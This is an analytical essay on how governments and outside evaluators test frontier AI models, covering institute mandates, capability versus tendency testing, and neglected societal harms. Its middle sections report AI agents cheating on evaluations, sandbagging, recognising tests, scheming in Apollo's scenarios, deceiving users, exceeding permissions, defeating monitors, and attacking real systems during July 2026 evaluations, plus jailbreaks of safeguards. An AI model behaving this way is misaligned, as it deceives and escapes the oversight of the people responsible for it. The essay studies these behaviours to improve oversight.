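| June 2025 | CAISI mandate | Cyber; biological; chemical; foreign influence and covert behaviour in adversaries' models |
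| September 2026 | White House Accord | Cyber; biological; chemical; unauthorised access to technical systems |

### New commitments in 2026

The accord in the last row is a voluntary commitment by leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord calls for safeguards in those four areas and for companies to commission independent external assessments. It also calls for them to monitor alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A company that had external assessors examine only the four areas would overlook alignment.

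Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities that August. A month later, the government still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders could therefore learn that a developer had agreed to the tests but could not check what they covered.

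CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). With so little money, the centre would struggle to widen its scope much even if its mandate allowed it.

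More changes may follow from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October to recommend a federal response to AI's risks within 120 days. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches among the force's subjects. These subjects are close to those on the existing list, so the force seems unlikely to add a domain such as discrimination or emotional dependence.

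In July 2026, Britain moved responsibility for its AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording could cover almost any harm, so the institute's published tests are a better guide to its priorities.

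### What the institutes tested in 2026

Cyberattacks have been the most visible subject of the British institute's recent work. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of the institute's results in cyber, chemistry and biology. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and one model completed a task that calls for up to ten years of human experience. Safeguards also improved, and the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's protections, grew from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

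UK AISI later tested several of the most capable models of 2026, and its findings covered different parts of the cyber row. Its successful attack on GPT-5.5's protections is a safeguard result. In tests before its public release, GPT-6 Astra took actions outside its assigned task, which is a finding about disposition. The institute also had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, at its April launch. The institute later reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

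A single "UK AISI" entry across the cyber row would be an incomplete record of these tests, because the institute also runs separate alignment tests, which belong under loss of control, and has studied persuasion. CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 covered biology and cyberattacks, in line with its mandate.

The British institute also chooses some models to test without asking their developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government needs no agreement to test it. On its website, the AI Security Institute reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

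UK AISI depends on companies' consent to test closed models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute access beforehand, the first time it had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. IT Pro, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that similar American organisations did get access, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies. Anthropic had not explained its decision.

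Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute might lose access to both companies' new models, after the White House reportedly asked the companies to let American bodies test first. If so, the US government was influencing whether the British government could act as an evaluator. The US government could also apply pressure through export restrictions. In June it had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which all but barred foreign users from them.

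Losing a government institute could also leave a domain without outside testing. Without UK AISI, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 might have had no outside evaluator for cyberattack or alignment. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies still choose whether to accept that help.

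### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how far a government can depart from its usual list when it doesn't need the company's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Much of this was ordinary testing of capabilities and security. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that evaluators using a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's model to respond to 94% of malicious prompts, compared with 8% for the American models.

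The evaluators also tested for political censorship. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that on politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers echoing the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. The underlying rates are less dramatic than that ratio sounds. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

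This domain came from government policy. America's AI Action Plan had called for officials to evaluate how closely Chinese models followed state narratives, as South China Morning Post's *Tech war* notes. NIST's announcement of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, listed censorship and security flaws as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security. NIST later also published a "CCP alignment score" for other models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

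The test addresses a real problem, since millions of people may rely on a chatbot for political information. But it measures only agreement with the Chinese party line, even for the American models CAISI included as a comparison, so a good score does not show that a model is fair on American politics or resists pressure from Washington. A coverage table should label the test "Chinese state narratives", because "political bias" would suggest a much wider test.

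### The European Union and China

The European Union has more legal power than Britain or the United States to require that a particular risk be evaluated. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model, and fine a company that refuses. The AI Office could therefore examine a risk such as manipulation over a developer's objections. But this power is for enforcing the law on models already offered in Europe, so it is unlikely to provide a routine test before each release.

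Z.ai worked on GLM-4.6 with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state tester and research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That relationship did not lead to an outside test of GLM-5.

China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination. A tester applying these rules could count some departures from the Chinese Communist Party's claims as defects, whereas CAISI counts repeating those claims as a defect. The rules also cover discrimination, which Britain has removed from its institute's focus. Readers therefore learn very little from an entry such as "tested by a government body" unless the domains tested are listed beside it.

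### Whether governments should concentrate on security

The best argument for the security focus is that governments know things other evaluators don't. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could test for national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A private biology laboratory can write hard questions about viruses, but it cannot easily check a model's answers against classified information about weapons programmes. CAISI can draw on specialists across the US government, and its 2026 agreements allow for classified testing. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where companies such as Irregular have plenty of expertise, and for safeguards, which outside researchers regularly break without secret knowledge.

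Severity is another reason to prioritise security, since an institute with limited staff could reasonably start with harms that might kill thousands of people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the change of name but accepted that national security is "an essential duty of any government", in a statement published in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. But severity per incident is only one way to rank risks. Biased advice given to millions of people can do a lot of damage without causing a disaster, and it can already be measured.

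Governments can also act on what they learn by warning hospitals and power companies, changing the law or bringing in the intelligence services, none of which METR or SecureBio can do. In November 2026, UK AISI told Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter in Parliament and called for an international agreement, a response that a private evaluator would have struggled to get.

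However, an institute's ties to government can create conflicts of interest. The press release that announced the British institute's new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to promote economic growth. AI Now, a research institute that studies AI's social effects, objected to the British institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, arguing that military and security uses of AI carry serious risks themselves. An institute that works with the military may be poorly placed to examine those uses critically.

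Critics mainly object that no public body now tests for some harms. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear whether the government had another plan for them. Anyone with ordinary customer access can test a released chatbot for bias, so the loss is smaller than if the government had stopped testing for weapons risks. But universities and charities rarely get a model before release, when the developer can still fix problems easily, and they have much less influence than a government when they ask for access.

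Kyle answered that the institute's scientists are not politicians and should not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". This is a fair objection to unelected researchers setting policy, but it doesn't rule out measuring bias. In its own careers experiment, the institute reported how a model's advice changed with the parents' wealth and left readers to judge whether the difference was acceptable. CAISI went further with DeepSeek, because its evaluators had to decide which political answers were misleading. If a government body can make that judgement about Chinese models, it can at least publish measurements of bias in domestic ones.

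On balance, governments are right to focus their scarce classified expertise on weapons and cyberattacks. But that does not justify excluding bias altogether, particularly in Britain, where the institute had already built tests for it. A separate public body could test for bias, with its own agreements for access to models before release.

Until a government institute covers the domains that governments leave out, developers have to fill the gap, which they can do by assigning those domains to private evaluators. OpenAI only partly did this for GPT-5, since it assigned three more organisations to biology, which both institutes were already covering. Some overlap is worthwhile, since an institute may keep its findings private or lose access shortly before a release. One private evaluator with the right to publish would guard against both problems in biology, and the others could work on other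 domains.

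## Deciding whether evaluators test tendencies as well as capabilities

After finding an evaluator for a domain, a developer still has to choose which of the three questions the evaluator will answer. Developers have usually chosen a capability evaluation. That can be enough for a weak model, because a model that can't plan a cyberattack won't carry one out, regardless of its tendencies or safeguards.

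A model can cause a disaster by itself only if it is able to, tries to, and gets past the people and systems guarding against it. Good evidence that any one of these conditions doesn't hold supports a claim that the risk is low. Ability is usually the easiest to measure, so it makes sense to start there. Once a model clearly has the ability, though, the developer has to show that it wouldn't try or that the attempt would fail.

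If the danger is misuse, a person supplies the intent, so the safety claim depends mainly on safeguards. GPT-5.5's hacking skills are an example. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI judged it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks, and OpenAI released a version to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find an attack on those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. The public had to take OpenAI's word for the safeguards, even though UK AISI had published a clear finding about the model's capabilities.

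If the danger is loss of control, the intent to cause harm would have to come from the model itself. A developer with a capable model therefore needs evidence about the model's tendencies and about the monitoring that would catch it acting on them.

### When a capability result stops being enough

In November 2025, METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was a low-risk step up from GPT-5 in its potential to automate AI research or to engage in "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. METR based this conclusion largely on the model's limited ability, estimating its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. But METR also assumed that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the incentives in its training.

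By June 2026 this kind of argument was much harder to make. When METR (2026) ran its time-horizon tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbade. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
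|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Even an evaluator interested only in Sol's abilities would have had to study its tendency to cheat, because the cheating made the capability score uninterpretable.

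METR said it had focused on capability because models' limited abilities were still a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than their alignment, and that it expected alignment to matter more as models improved. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

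Apollo Research's findings on OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. The table below draws on Apollo's published summaries of its work for system cards.

| Date | Model | Apollo's finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
| December 2024 | o1 | Capable of basic scheming |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming |
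| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of sabotaging AI research, above the human baselines |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the comparison models |

Until the end of 2025, Apollo could usually reassure readers by saying that a model was not capable of causing a catastrophe. In more recent summaries, it cites low rates of bad behaviour or says that a model seems no worse than its predecessors. Comparing a model with its predecessors is weaker reassurance, because it assumes that they were safe. Risk could also build up unnoticed if each model were only slightly worse than the one before.

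A developer can estimate when it needs evidence about tendencies from the top of the evaluator's uncertainty range. If a model at that level would still be too weak to do serious harm, a capability evaluation may be enough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of the range was just under six hours, and METR was comfortable calling the model low-risk. For Sol, there was no usable upper limit. The developer should commission work on tendencies before capability evidence stops being enough, since evaluators need time to design tests and may need records that the developer has not been keeping.

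### From artificial scenarios to real incidents

Apollo's tests of o1 in December 2024 were an early attempt to study a model's tendencies, though they mainly established what it could do. Apollo tested six frontier models, including o1, for "in-context scheming", in which a model learns from the material it is given that its goal conflicts with its developer's and then covertly pursues its own. The scenarios for o1 examined whether it would interfere with oversight, try to copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data, and whether it would deny doing so afterwards. Apollo found that o1 could scheme in a basic way and sometimes did. But several of the six models schemed after being strongly nudged to pursue a goal, so the tests are better evidence that models can scheme than of how often they would.

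Apollo also had limited evidence about why o1 acted as it did. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, Apollo had no access to the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Apollo instead asked o1 to summarise its reasoning, but the summaries may not have matched the actual reasoning.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. The researchers tested four tendencies: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and helping people do harm. They also tested the models' ability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight. They found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's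 own models. The tests used simulated settings, with some of the safeguards around the models switched off.

OpenAI (2025) argued that such exchanges expose each company's models to new and challenging scenarios. This is useful because a company may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on its own tests. Rivals also have the expertise and equipment that many outside evaluators lack. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out in August. Companies that expect to evaluate each other again may also be reluctant to criticize each other harshly.

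Apollo and OpenAI later built a larger set of 26 evaluations for covert actions such as lying, sabotage and sandbagging, and used it to check whether a new training method reduced this behaviour. Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Apollo said the models' growing ability to recognise its tests complicated the results. Part of the fall may have come from models behaving better when they suspected they were being tested.

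The same problem affected Apollo's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that month. Apollo examined a saved version of the model for strategic deception, sandbagging and evaluation awareness. It found evidence that the model deliberately underperformed and strong evidence that it recognised tests. Apollo and UK AISI each had only a few days with the model, which was probably not enough time to design and check scenarios so realistic that it would not recognise them as tests.

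METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 relied much less on invented scenarios. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined what the companies' AI agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether those attempts could succeed. These three questions correspond to the three columns of the coverage table, applied to loss of control.

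To answer the first question, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and evidence from the companies' own use of agents. It found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or stealth.

For the second question, METR put little weight on standard tests of tendencies or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It collected real incidents of agents misbehaving, drawing on system cards, private reports from the companies and its own evaluations. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports 44 such incidents. METR rated them by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user intended and by how much it had done to avoid detection. It also considered what the companies' training rewarded.

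METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Incident reports have the advantage of describing real behaviour, but they include only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed and chose to share.

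To address the third question, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring agents. The researcher played the role of an AI model and defeated existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because monitors have access to a model's written reasoning but had no access to the researcher's thoughts.

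From these three answers, METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. A capability evaluation alone could have settled whether agents might start a rogue deployment only if it had shown that they were too weak to do so. METR's finding about motive depended on the incidents, and its confidence that a company could regain control depended partly on what it knew about monitoring.

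### Claude Opus 5.5 and the four claims at OpenAI

The shift has not been steady. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement limited to AI research and development, and stated that its summary did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It had API access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

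A reader of the launch announcement could easily have thought that an external evaluator had tested the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR as an external evaluator and, in the next sentence, reports that Opus 5.5 was the best-performing model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which is the company's own alignment test and covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is clearer because it cites external testing in support of its finding on AI research, and for alignment refers to the company's August risk report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

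METR reviewed the misalignment section of that report, but the review appeared on 20 October, four weeks after the model's release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In a coverage table for Opus 5.5, METR therefore belongs in the first column for its own tests. The October review belongs with the August report, since METR did not test the tendencies of Opus 5.5 for it.

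The work Apollo agreed to do at OpenAI in November is much closer to a full disposition evaluation. Apollo will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions.

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
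3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Most earlier external work on scheming tested something like the second claim. The other three make evaluation awareness less of a problem. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, Apollo may still find that the model's training rewarded deception, or that the model misbehaved while doing real work for OpenAI's staff. The fourth claim supports the third, because an absence of known incidents is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed any that occurred.

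All four claims could be true of a model that later turns out to be dangerous. Its training might have produced a harmful goal nobody intended to reward, or it might not have had a good opportunity to cause harm yet. But the claims can fail separately, so Apollo has several chances to find a problem.

### What the July 2026 incidents add

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's live systems during a cyber evaluation. In its August account of the investigation, METR reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

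These incidents are the best available argument for testing tendencies early. OpenAI was trying to measure what its agents could do, and the harm came from what they chose to do to score well. A capability evaluation that uses strong agents with realistic tools can therefore be dangerous itself. Before running one, a developer needs some evidence about how the agents behave when a task is hard and they could complete it by forbidden means.

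The harm also occurred during a developer's own testing, so an external evaluation in the weeks before public release would have come too late, even if it had tested for the right thing. This supports testing models while the developer is still training them or has just begun to use them internally.

METR's May report had identified a pattern of agents overreaching to complete difficult tasks. The July attack was far larger than a typical incident, but the apparent motive was similar. External evidence about tendencies had therefore pointed to roughly the right kind of behaviour two months earlier, but it evidently did not lead OpenAI to contain its agents well enough. A new evaluation would be no more useful if the developer ignored it.

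Better containment might have prevented all of these breaches without anyone studying the agents' tendencies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) attributes recent incidents of this kind to weaknesses in the developers' monitoring and containment, so the incidents also strengthen the case for safeguard tests. But engineers design containment around what they expect agents to attempt, and they will underestimate this if they assume their agents are obedient.

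It also makes sense for outsiders to do some of the testing, because developers use their own alignment tests while training a model, and the model may learn to pass them without acquiring the wider behaviour. Apollo research published in July found that reinforcement learning, as companies use it on real products, makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe will earn a reward. An external evaluator can keep its scenarios from the developer until training ends, and it has less to gain from the release.

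### Evaluation awareness

The most serious objection to disposition evaluations is that models may realise they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. If a model suspects a test, it is much harder to interpret results about whether it deceives people when it thinks they won't find out. Tests of biological knowledge can still work in that case, as long as the model tries its best. Evaluation awareness affects models from more than one company. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had observed.

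When a model may suspect it is being tested, evaluators can read its chain of thought, count how often it mentions a test, and report the results for those runs separately. This works only if the model writes down its suspicions. Evaluators can also build more realistic scenarios. Anthropic based some of its tests for Opus 5.5 on real incidents and added longer tasks and impossible ones.

The best answer is to rely less on tests. An agent writing code for a developer's staff is doing real work, and evaluators can search the records of that work for deception or attempts to exceed its permissions. METR took a similar approach in its May report, which relied on incidents, and Apollo's third claim is an extension of the idea. A model might still treat ordinary work as a test, but if it then behaved well all the time, the main worry would be that it might later stop.

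Some evaluators may decide that the result isn't worth publishing. In February 2026, Apollo had an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was assigned to assess its alignment risks. According to its summary, Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. The summary gives no reason. Evaluation awareness is a likely explanation, given Apollo's findings on Sonnet 4.5 less than five months earlier, but the summary doesn't confirm it.

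Whatever the reason, Opus 4.6 shows that a developer can assign a domain to a qualified evaluator and still get no finding. Apollo's summary dates the assessment to the day Anthropic released the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the release was the right decision but that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was "breaking down". A coverage table should list this as "Apollo, declined", because Apollo's name alone would suggest a completed test and a blank would hide the attempt.

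Anthropic also got outside help with the question from METR (2026), which in March reviewed the company's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Such a review is useful when a direct test fails, because reviewers can ask what else supports the developer's conclusion. A developer could agree beforehand with the evaluator on what to do if the evaluator's scenarios don't work, such as spending the remaining time on incident records.

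### Disagreement about what counts as a pass

Capability thresholds are imperfect, but they give evaluators a standard to test against. METR, for example, could say that Sol did not appear to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. There is no comparable agreement on how often a model may deceive users before a developer should delay its release.

Even a very low rate can be hard to judge. If a model took covert actions in 0.4% of cases, a million tasks would produce 4,000 of them. Apollo designed its scenarios to tempt models, so o3's rate in ordinary use is presumably lower, but the test doesn't measure that rate directly. A single act of sabotage in a developer's training system might also matter more than thousands of small lies about whether a program works.

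Apollo often deals with this by comparing a new model with earlier ones. The comparison helps reveal a sudden change, but it can't show that the earlier models were acceptable. Developers could keep the standard from drifting by using one older model as a permanent reference.

A second approach is to assess specific claims that evidence could disprove. OpenAI can investigate whether any model has attempted subversion during internal use without agreeing with Apollo on an acceptable rate. One confirmed case would disprove the third claim. OpenAI and Apollo would still have to decide what counts as an attempt, preferably before Apollo looks at the records. METR's scales for overreach and deceptiveness would help because they distinguish a minor shortcut from a serious breach.

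Tendencies are worth testing even without agreed thresholds, though the lack of thresholds is a reason to be careful with headline scores. Developers already assume that their models will behave acceptably when they decide to release them, and an external evaluator can at least make that assumption explicit.

### Dependence on the developer's records

Outsiders can measure a model's hacking skills with little more than access to the model. But to understand its tendencies, they often need information about its training that only the developer has. The developer can therefore influence their conclusions even if it doesn't edit their report.

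METR has repeatedly used information from the companies whose models it evaluates. For GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its own capability and monitoring results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). For the sabotage review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and answered more than two dozen questions. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

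Even with full cooperation, evidence may be unavailable after an incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but could not run the model again to test an explanation.

The obvious remedy is to let evaluators inspect the records themselves. METR now recommends analysing both a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Apollo will be able to do some of this at OpenAI, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

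An evaluator with this access still depends on the developer to keep accurate records and hand over the right ones. But it can compare sources that would be hard to falsify together, such as training data, saved versions of the model and staff interviews. It can also run its own experiments to check the developer's claims. A claim that training did not reward deception is much more credible if an evaluator can search the training tasks for cases where deception earned a high score.

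### False reassurance

The final objection is that a disposition evaluation may give false reassurance. A model that has become better at hiding its misbehaviour will appear to have improved, and its developer can then use a favourable external report to defend a mistaken decision.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes visible faults in the model, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these faults, and reasoned that the same practices would probably also have revealed worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

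This reasoning seems to treat bad behaviour as good news, which makes some sense because the visible faults are evidence about OpenAI's ability to detect problems. METR credited OpenAI for particular practices, including avoiding training against the chain of thought. A developer that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to stop writing them down. Still, catching clumsy misbehaviour is only modest evidence that a company would catch skilful misbehaviour.

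Opus 5.5 achieved the best score any model had received on Anthropic's alignment audit. This could mean that the model was safer, or that its training had fitted it to the audit. The reasoning behind METR's warning about OpenAI's models applies here too. METR also concluded that a conventional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because evaluators would need deep access to internal systems.

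However, readers could still be reassured if developers refused to commission disposition evaluations. Anthropic published its audit score without an external alignment test of Opus 5.5 from METR, and the score could still impress readers. An outsider with enough information can tell readers when a developer is more confident than its evidence justifies, as METR did in May when it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

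A good result is most likely to mislead when the evaluator doesn't explain what the tests could have missed. METR said in its report on Sol that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions. Evaluators could also directly estimate how sensitive their tests are. One method is to deliberately train a hidden fault into a model and see whether the evaluators find it. If they miss it, a clean result on the model being evaluated deserves little weight.

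### What each kind of test needs from the developer

A developer should decide which kinds of evaluation it wants before it negotiates access. The requirements below are for models that may be capable of serious harm.

| | Capability evaluation | Disposition evaluation | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | A version that doesn't refuse, with good tools and plenty of computing power | The launch candidate, the version staff use, and saved versions from training | The exact product that will launch, including its filters and monitoring |
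| **Information** | Advice on getting the best performance, and the developer's own scores for comparison | Chain of thought, training data and rewards, incident reports and monitoring records | The list of requests the safeguards should block, and how staff respond to alerts |
| **People** | Technical support | Researchers who trained the model and can explain its behaviour | Staff who can fix a weakness during the test |
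| **Timing** | Before release, and in a secure environment | During training and internal use, with follow-up after incidents | Before release, with time to test again after a fix |

A developer can support a capability evaluation with API access and a few weeks' notice, which helps explain why these evaluations are so common. METR's work on Sol shows that evaluators can also learn something about tendencies through an API. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about its practices. This was far better than Apollo's access to o1, but METR still could not determine whether training was teaching the model to evade monitoring.

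Evaluators who test safeguards need the final product and enough time to retest it. A developer can avoid a gap like the one in GPT-5.5's testing by giving the evaluator that found a problem a few days to test each fix.

Evaluations of a model's tendencies require the earliest preparation. A developer can create a version of a finished model without guardrails, but it can't recover saved versions it has deleted or monitoring records it never kept. Before the training run begins, it therefore has to decide what an outside evaluator will need, so that it can save that material from the start.

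## Societal and present-day harms left out of external testing

Most of the outside evaluations described so far deal with weapons, cyberattacks and models that act against their developers. People also attribute present-day harms to AI, including biased decisions, leaks of personal information, fake sexual images and emotional dependence on chatbots. Developers rarely ask outsiders to test for these before a release, largely because of catastrophic-risk framing, which defines the risks that matter as those involving mass casualties, very large damage or loss of control.

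### How the framing narrows what outsiders test

The narrowing happens in three steps:

1. A severity bar keeps the harm out of the developer's framework. Under OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category, emotional dependence could fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" test however many people it affects, because it builds up over months. Biased hiring advice would probably fail the "net new" test, because older software also discriminated.
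2. A harm outside the framework has no capability threshold, so no rule calls for a test when a new model might make it worse.
3. The developer engages no evaluator. When OpenAI listed the main subjects of its independent evaluations in 2025, it named biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming.

These steps can reinforce one another. If developers never pay anyone to study a harm, methods for testing it will develop slowly. Developers can then leave it off the list because nobody can measure it, and measurability is another of OpenAI's criteria.

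External evaluators can test for a risk that has no threshold, as they did for scheming and psychosocial harm in GPT-5. Scheming, however, still fits the catastrophic framing.

Developers rarely explain why they leave risks out. Stelling and colleagues gave one company, whose criteria for including risks closely resemble OpenAI's, a score of 10% for justifying and documenting its exclusions. Readers could guess why its framework omitted persuasion and loss of control, but the company had not stated which criterion each failed.

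Some laws and research use the same framing. Brundage and colleagues examined whether company policies and regulations cover what they call "emergent social phenomena", a category that includes emotional dependence on AI, AI-induced psychosis and help with self-harm. They found that company policies and the European code partly cover it, while the Californian and New York laws do not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, notes that misalignment could cause many harms short of catastrophe, but some definitions omit them to keep the analysis focused on specific hazards.

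### What developers and outsiders report

The most detailed evidence on who evaluates these harms comes from Reuel and colleagues' *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025). The researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, and 248 sources in which outsiders had evaluated models. They scored the reporting on seven categories of impact from 0 to 3:

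- 0 meant no evaluation.
- 1 meant a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for a problem.
- 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method.
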